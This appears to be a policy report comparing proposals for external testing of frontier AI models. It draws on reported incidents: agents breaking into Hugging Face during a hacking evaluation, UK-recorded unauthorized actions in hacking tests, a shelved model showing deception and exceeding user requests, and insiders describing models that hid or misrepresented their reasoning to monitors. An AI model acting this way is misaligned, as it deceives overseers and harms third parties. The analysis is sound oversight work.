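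A mandatory test before release could not have prevented the attack, because it happened during an evaluation. A power to block releases would not have helped either, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Outside testers running the same evaluation would have had to contain the same agents. Axios reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in which Anthropic and OpenAI models did something unauthorized in hacking tests, such as trying to set up fake online identities or to slip malicious code into an open-source project. A law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities therefore also needs rules about where and how testers do it.

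Disclosure could have helped only if it had covered early warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed activity on a message board and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who responded to a security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and the company soon resumed its hacking evaluations. If OpenAI had been required to report every unauthorized internet connection, someone would have had to collect these signs in one place. A regulator would then have had about six weeks to understand the report and intervene, which is little time for an office that only receives documents.

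OpenAI's account of how it discovered the attack differs from the one in California's complaint. The company says its own security alert led it to the agents on July 19, and that it linked them to the break-in and notified Hugging Face the next day. Either way, the agents were active for days before the company understood what they were doing.

Rules about safeguards inside the company would probably have had the best chance of stopping the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards it uses for its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Measuring a model's full hacking ability may require turning off the filters that make it refuse, as OpenAI did, but it does not obviously require giving up the monitoring that could catch it attacking a real company. An authority with power over internal testing could have required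 that monitoring.

The coalition's demand comes closer to this than Amodei's, because it covers AI development and internal deployment as well as release. But even a check before internal deployment might come too late. OpenAI says that in May and June, while it was still training the models, agents found ways to communicate and reach the internet.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking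 with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Opponents of regulation can cite this as proof that company standards work. OpenAI's own staff found the problem, and the company quickly gave up the launch of a product it had described as state-of-the-art, without a regulator requiring it.

Supporters of regulation can reply that OpenAI chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and could have chosen otherwise. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called an earlier pause by the company in August a positive sign. She argued that companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. Axios noted that nothing assures they will. OpenAI shelved Astra under intense scrutiny, two months after the Hugging Face attack and less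 than two weeks after the coalition's letter, so its choice is weak evidence of what it or a competitor would do when fewer people were watching.

For this model, an outside test or a power to block it would have led to the same outcome. SB 53 did not bring the case to light, because it requires a transparency report only when a company releases a model. OpenAI confirmed the decision after a newspaper reported it.

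One shelved model is too little evidence to judge how well company standards work. Outsiders would also need to know how often a company found similar problems and released the model anyway, and companies hold most of that information. This is a reason to want outside testers who can publish their results, even if no authority can block a release.

### What employees told Axios

Mills (2026) reported on November 24, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios about models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could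 solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

The sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many of their colleagues share these views or check the test results behind them. But neither company's published reply denied the concerns. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

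These concerns create a problem for any law that applies only at release, because one option under discussion is to keep future frontier models inside the companies. A regulator that could only block releases would have no power over those models, while the company continued to use them for its own research. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." California already receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but the public cannot tell whether they include what the employees described.

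These concerns also weaken Amodei's second premise. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Such a model could presumably deceive an outside tester too. A legislature that takes this warning seriously has less reason to rely on a good test result and more reason to restrict what companies train in the first place. Amodei accepts that governments may need more aggressive measures if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes.

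### Is the evidence sufficient?

Rubio-Licht writes that the Trump administration has made clear it does not believe AI poses the kind of risks the industry warns about. The record so far gives this position some support. The Hugging Face attack exposed limited private data and injured nobody, and Anthropic has used Mythos Preview mainly to find flaws so that others can repair them. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, though they warn that the transition may be tumultuous.

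One of the outside investigators of the attack interprets the same record very differently. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the investigator called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one. The claim that it might be the last is a prediction, as is much of the case for acting now. Amodei writes that the risks are "clearly here". He is right that the ability to cause harm exists, but a catastrophe on the scale the state laws describe has not happened, so lawmakers have to decide whether that ability alone is enough reason to act.

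Others accept the danger but prefer a different remedy. *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, in The Decoder, reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents. The researchers would establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior, and whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. For the Hugging Face attack, such an investigation would have been more useful than a test before release, especially if OpenAI had not controlled what the investigators could examine. But these investigations start only after a serious incident.

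## What outside testing do governments already require?

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires an outsider to test every frontier model before release. The EU comes closest, because its law requires developers to test their most powerful models and lets the European Commission conduct its own examination of a model and have it withdrawn. The US federal government relies on a voluntary review and on promises from six companies, although officials restricted three models in June 2026. China requires an assessment before a public launch, but it mainly covers what a chatbot says, and the provider may carry it out.

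| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who does the testing or audit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Binding | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The developer and independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
| US executive order of June 2 | Voluntary | The federal government |
| US accord of September 29 | Voluntary | An auditor or evaluator that the company hires |
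| British government testing | Voluntary | The UK AI Security Institute |
| Australian AI standards law | Proposed | Independent evaluators |
| Chinese rules on generative AI services | Binding for services open to the public | The provider or a firm it hires, with review by the regulator |

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the models that American statutes call frontier models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk.

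Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four duties. It must evaluate the model using standardized protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply.

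Testing is legally required, but developers can have their own staff do it. Jordan Mills (2026), in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, points out that the EU has also not specified which evaluation methods would satisfy its requirement. Two developers could therefore test for the same danger and produce results that cannot be compared.

### When the Code of Practice calls for outsiders

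The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that explains how to meet these duties. Developers that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show it some other way. Meta refused to sign when the Code came out, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter contains the EU's nearest equivalent to mandatory external testing. Before release, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect the company's confidential information. The Code excuses the developer in two cases:

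- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full risk assessment. The developer must know the earlier model well, and the new one must not score higher on relevant benchmarks or differ in a way likely to increase the risk.
- The developer has looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and has failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

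The first exception saves developers from repeating expensive tests after a minor update. It should rarely apply to a company's most capable model yet, which will normally beat its predecessor on the benchmarks. The second is more troubling, because a shortage of evaluators is most likely for the newest and least understood dangers. A developer that searched in good faith and found no evaluator could release the model without any outside test and still comply with the Code.

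Developers also keep much control over how test results are interpreted. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When a model refuses a dangerous request during a test of its abilities, the tester cannot tell whether it was unable to help or unwilling. OpenAI took the cautious approach of counting such refusals as successes, treating the model as capable. Another company could count them as failures and report that its model is less dangerous, and readers comparing the two reports might not notice why the results differed.

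The Code does require developers to justify some of their decisions, including the level of risk they accept. But Martino Lena argues that it lets them decide how much justification is enough. She considers it overly optimistic for the EU to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast. Instead, she proposes that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, publish a list of the decisions that rely on developers' judgment, so that every company has to explain the same ones. This would make it easier to challenge a bad decision, though the company could still go ahead with it.

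### What the Commission can do

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. Three articles of the Act set out its main powers:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information from the developer.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this if the documents do not settle whether the developer has complied, or in order to investigate a systemic risk.
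3. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The last power is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because a developer that fails to comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the imaginary company Northmere, which has revenue of $2 billion, 3 percent would be $60 million, or sixty times California's maximum for a single violation.

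According to Jordan Mills, the Commission can require access to source code, model weights, hosting infrastructure and internal systems, and the developer must remove technical restrictions that hinder that access. No American state has comparable powers over a frontier model.

The EU therefore already has binding powers to test a model and to take it off the market, but there is no fixed point at which it must use them. A developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, and the Commission has no duty to evaluate it first. If officials do not suspect a problem, a dangerous model could be in use for months before they examine it.

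It is unclear whether the Commission has used these powers. Martino Lena, writing three months after they took effect, describes them as available and gives no example of their use, but the Commission could have demanded documents without announcing it. Lena also reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies, which would give officials regular access to models without waiting for a formal investigation.

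### The US order of June 2

In the United States, the main federal process for examining frontier models is voluntary. President Trump created it by executive order on June 2, 2026. In the opening of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House refuses to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". The law firm Alston & Bird explains in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (Alston Privacy) that companies do not have to participate and that the order expressly does not authorize licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements.

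A participating developer gives the government access to a new model for up to 30 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, this period comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. News reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. But a developer may work with partners for weeks before a general launch, and may change both the model and its safeguards. The government could then have tested something rather different from what the public receives. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted no more than 14.

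The National Security Agency administers the benchmarks for this process, and they are classified. Ropes &amp; Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. Secrecy is understandable for tests of hacking ability, since publishing the questions could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good.

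The benchmarks are secret, and so was the framework for the voluntary tests as of September. The administration had finalized it in August but not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Jordan Mills also raises a concern about the reviewers' independence. The body that carries out the reviews is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency known for technical work, but the Associated Press reported in November that the body's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If political officials can influence the reviewers, a company has reason to worry about that influence as well as its test results.

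### The accord of September 29

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a further set of promises at the White House on September 29. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, call the document "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes its terms at length, gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises four layers of control:

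1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
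4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The first layer improves on many release rules because it starts during training. It also responds directly to the July attack on Hugging Face.

The third layer requires less than it may seem to, because the outsider has to assess whether the company's controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could correctly report that a weak filter works as designed. The wording also doesn't require the outsider to test the model, so the company could choose an audit of its procedures instead. The Illinois audit has a similar gap, but it comes with rules on access, independence and publication.

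The accord does not define "independent" or "robust", set a level of acceptable risk, or provide a penalty. Wheeler (2026), in the Brookings Institution commentary *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Trump himself praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

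Companies could also decline to take part. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. It also reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the draft. So one of the companies that the commitments are meant to restrain apparently chose their wording, though this does not make the commitments worthless.

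The accord may still have some legal effect. If a company copies the accord's promises into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, California can enforce them. A company that advertises an independent audit it never commissioned might also face a claim that it misled the public, similar to the one California has brought against OpenAI. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

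### The deadlines agreed on December 3

The accord contained no dates, but on December 3 the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its technical controls in place. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, in which the companies only "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date.

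These dates make it easier to notice a broken promise. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

The sequence is also odd because the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the auditors to check. This could help if the auditors improve the standards, but they would then be auditing rules they had helped to write. Because each company sets its own minimum, six audits could each measure something different.

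### Does the government already approve releases?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, suggests that American practice is stricter than all this implies. It says that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before the release of an advanced model, would in effect formalize "the Trump administration’s current approach". The article makes this comparison in passing and offers no evidence for it.

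The best evidence comes from June, when the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, about ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, days after unveiling them. On June 26, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had about 20 approved customers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

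OpenAI called this a temporary step and said it should not become "the long-term default". Its agreement was formally voluntary, but the request was hard to refuse because the government had shown two weeks earlier that it could force an Anthropic product off the market.

ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said in July that the government was deciding which companies and other organizations could use new models. Until then, developers had mostly made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases by private companies.

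Hashim and colleagues have a point about those two months. The government kept one model off the market and chose the customers for another, which is close to what a licensing authority does. But a licensing system covers every developer above some threshold, and those developers know in advance what to submit and what standard to meet. In June, the administration negotiated with two companies case by case. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, described the result as "No law. No process. No oversight."

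The decisions were also difficult to assess because officials had not stated a standard. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, said he had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models. He works for an AI security company and had not necessarily seen everything the government had. Officials had published no test that Fable failed, so outsiders could not tell whether he or the government was right.

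The evidence that this was still the practice in December is much weaker. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly in September, and its own staff decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that, on the day of the accord, Trump promised the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". None of the accord's four layers requires a company to ask the government before releasing a model.

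The administration still made requests. In September, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British government testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to a report cited in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request was an attempt to control who sees a model before release, which falls short of approving the release.

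The phrase "current approach" is therefore too strong. US law does not require approval, and the public record shows something like an approval requirement only in the summer. Developers still have good reason to cooperate with a nominally voluntary review, because they cannot rule out another ban.

### Britain, Australia and China

Outside testing is voluntary in Britain. The UK AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government testers, but it depends on developers for access. This arrangement proved weak in the autumn. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give the institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. Whatever the reason, the institute had no power to change that decision. Days later, Amodei committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. In a BBC interview on December 6, Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory testing on behalf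 of the British government.

Australia's government has proposed AI standards legislation that would require frontier companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluation of their models and to notify the government quickly of incidents, Jordan Mills reports. The proposal followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed government files linked to an older data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program. Requiring companies to allow evaluation would be a narrower duty than requiring their models to pass it. Parliament has not passed the law, and the government has not specified which tests would satisfy it.

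China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a provider to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, oversees the process. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

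Unlike the EU's rules and the American accord, the assessment has a measurable standard. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee asked providers to test a service against a bank of questions, including at least 500 that it should refuse to answer. The service had to refuse at least 95 percent of those it was given. Providers could run the test themselves or hire someone else to.

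Most of the dangers on the committee's list concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy. A model could pass by refusing to discuss forbidden political subjects and still be able to break into a computer network. China also has voluntary guidance on misuse for weapons and on loss of control, in a governance framework that the same committee updated in 2025.

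## What would the leading proposals require?

The leading American proposals would all require outsiders to check the work of the largest AI developers. They differ mainly in what happens after a bad result. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act would still let a company release the model unless officials intervened. The MONITOR Act would require the company to get approval first, and the SAFE AI Act would require the model to meet government safety standards. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of them.

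### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, the same month as Amodei's essay. It is a list of recommendations to legislators and covers only the largest developers. The main duties are as follows:

1. The developer tests its models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated R&D that could speed up the other three. It publishes a summary of the results and a safety framework, and certifies every year that it has followed the framework.
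2. It publishes a system card when it releases a model that is materially more capable in one of those areas than its earlier models, or has materially weaker safeguards.
3. At least every six months, it publishes a risk report on all the models it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. The report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards.
4. An independent evaluator reads the unredacted report, examines the company's most capable models, questions the company and publishes a review. Developers would have to start hiring evaluators within six months of the law's enactment.
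5. The developer reports critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days of discovering them.
6. If the agency finds one of four listed violations, it can seek a remedy. Legislators would choose which remedies to allow.

The risk report is the most demanding part. The public version should allow a reader to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything the company knows. The three state laws require companies to summarize their assessments but don't hold the summaries to this standard. The standard will be hard to meet for biological risks, because the details that would convince a skeptical reader may also help an attacker. The evaluator therefore has to say whether the company's redactions were appropriate.

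The evaluator would also have to say whether it disagrees with the company's overall assessment of each risk. That goes well beyond the Illinois audit, in which the auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information, but the company generally could not otherwise restrict what they publish, including complaints about how it treated them.

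The rule on incidents is weaker. Anthropic adopted California's narrow definition a month before the attack on Hugging Face came to light. Under that definition, OpenAI would have had the same argument for not reporting the attack as it had under SB 53.

### Why the framework is not an approval gate

Under an approval gate, no model can be released until someone approves it. Under Anthropic's proposal, an evaluator would instead conduct reviews on a set schedule. If a company published a risk report in January and released a new model in February, the evaluator might not review the company's account of that model until the next report in July. The company would have to publish a system card in February, but it would write the card itself.

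Blocking is also optional. The framework offers several "possible approaches" to an authority that could "block or deter" unsafe models, and a legislature could satisfy the second verb with fines. In the version that Anthropic describes, the agency could act on four grounds:

- The company has not completed or published a required document or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
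- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It could stop a launch over missing paperwork, but because the ground based on danger covers models "as deployed", that ground would normally apply only once a model was in use. Anthropic also suggests several restraints on this power, including that the agency might have to ask a court for these remedies.

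Anthropic explains this caution by saying that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. It says policymakers could begin with a lighter version and revisit it as models and evaluators improve. That is sensible if the tests are still unreliable. But Amodei argued for acting now because Congress takes years to legislate while models improve in months. Starting with a lighter law would require Congress to act quickly twice, first to pass the law and later to strengthen it.

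### The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. A company spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But on several points that the framework had left open, the draft adopts the option that restrains the government most.

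The framework had suggested exploring licenses for evaluators, but under the draft they would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own qualifications. The framework had also listed court enforcement as one possible safeguard. Under the draft, Commerce could enforce the rules only by petitioning a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to either Commerce or the evaluators. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws define as catastrophic. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce.

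Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. It would displace state laws on frontier safety and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so tightening the rules would require another act of Congress. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53, objects that the draft requires the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. This objection may matter less than the others, since Commerce's petition would have to explain that harm anyway.

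Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's language on state law was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place more duties on developers as they grow.

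Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government, and hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance. These provisions closely follow the state laws, and the audit requirement is nearly the same as the one in Illinois. But a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with vague promises. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day of noncompliance would count as a new violation.

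The incident rule is also stricter than the state laws. It covers any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt, and any unauthorized access to its weights. Developers have 72 hours to report. The rule would almost certainly have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

The largest companies, those that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years and earned more than $5 billion, must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO has continuing access to the company's records, staff and systems, and it reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The process then runs to a timetable:

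1. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done, or will do, about the problems the IVO found.
2. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
3. The company must send the government a summary of the findings, together with that opinion, within 30 days of receiving the original report.

If new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, the IVO must issue a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident. These rules apply to models a company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

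The IVO judges whether the company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill puts no numbers on this test, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree. A model expected to bring large medical advances could pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one. Each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a license, and the Under Secretary must find them adequate. The bill does not explicitly require the IVO to test the model, though a biological safeguard would be hard to judge without trying to get past it.

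A company can also fail the assessment without breaking any rule. It faces a fine if it refuses to hire an IVO, denies it access, misses a report or misrepresents the facts. If it fails the assessment and rejects the IVO's advice, the IVO says so in its opinion, but the company isn't penalized for that alone. The IVO, by contrast, can lose its license if models it has verified prove inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix.

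Under a separate part of the bill, an IVO that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and that the Secretary can renew a final order only on a new finding. A company that defies an order could pay up to $10 million a day.

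According to the same summary, this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore limit the government as well as empower it. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports that the administration forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June by requiring export licenses. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials who feared a catastrophe would have to use the new procedure, with its written findings and deadlines, though they might still try to justify an export restriction on other grounds.

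### Trahan's revision

Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on November 19, according to her announcement (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three main bills before Congress. It still relies on independent verifiers, lets the government block dangerous models, and contains no binding federal safety standards.

The revision's most important change is that it lets stronger state laws stand. The July version would have barred states from imposing new frontier safety duties on developers, and its sponsors had the laws of California, New York and Illinois in mind. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revision, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

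### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave testing to independent verification organizations. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would also bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the regulator had approved it, which the FRONTIER Act would not.

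The FRONTIER Act and MONITOR differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model goes ahead unless the Secretary acts, so an understaffed agency may let a dangerous model through, while under MONITOR the same agency would hold up safe models.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and wanted legislation to require them at every company. These monitors could see a model long before its release. An approval requirement that applies only to release would not by itself cover the internal models that worried employees at Anthropic and OpenAI.

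### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of their Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19. The text followed on December 2 as a discussion draft, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

Rep. Sara Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft takes this principle further than the other two bills, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. They report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release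 that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Two other provisions of the draft have no counterpart in their account of the rival bills. The first would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which might have given Hugging Face a straightforward claim against OpenAI. The second would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already carries out voluntary reviews, make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources it puts into them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, though the draft would not oblige it to.

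The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other duties would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this the draft's biggest problem, given how fast the technology is moving. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was no faster on its most important requirement, that the largest companies hire an IVO. The Under Secretary would have had 180 days to write rules for licensing IVOs, and the companies would then have had a year from the first suitable license to hire one. If the rules had taken the full 180 days, that deadline would have fallen about a year and a half after enactment at the earliest. Under either bill, somebody has to write the standards and train the testers, and a shorter deadline would not speed up that work.

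The SAFE AI Act is also the least settled of the three. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from experts and the committees that would handle it.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI has also asked Congress for federal rules. In June it published a blueprint whose main requirements include evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that outsiders can compare across companies, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", meaning a condition on selling to the government. The gate would give companies a commercial reason to comply, but it would not keep an unsafe model from other customers.

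The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that the duties in the blueprint depend on earlier steps that OpenAI does not spell out, including test methods that nobody has developed yet. Nobody can compare two companies' evaluations, for example, without a common method. The objection also applies to the congressional bills, especially the SAFE AI Act, under which a company's permission to release its product depends on the standard. Those bills at least name an official who must write the missing rules.

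OpenAI's leaders have continued to ask for standards. Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4 that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had called for standards that would ensure people "remain in control of the future".

### The proposals compared

| | Who tests or assesses | When | Against what standard | Who can block | When duties start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | The developer, then an independent evaluator | Developer at release; evaluator reviews six-monthly risk reports | No significant risk of catastrophe after safeguards | An agency or court, if legislators choose that option | Outside review within six months of enactment |
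| FRONTIER Act, July version | A licensed IVO, for the largest developers | At least every six months, and when the risk changes | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent | Frameworks and audits after one year; IVOs one year after the first suitable license |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Before release | The regulator's conditions for approval | The regulator, by withholding approval | No date reported |
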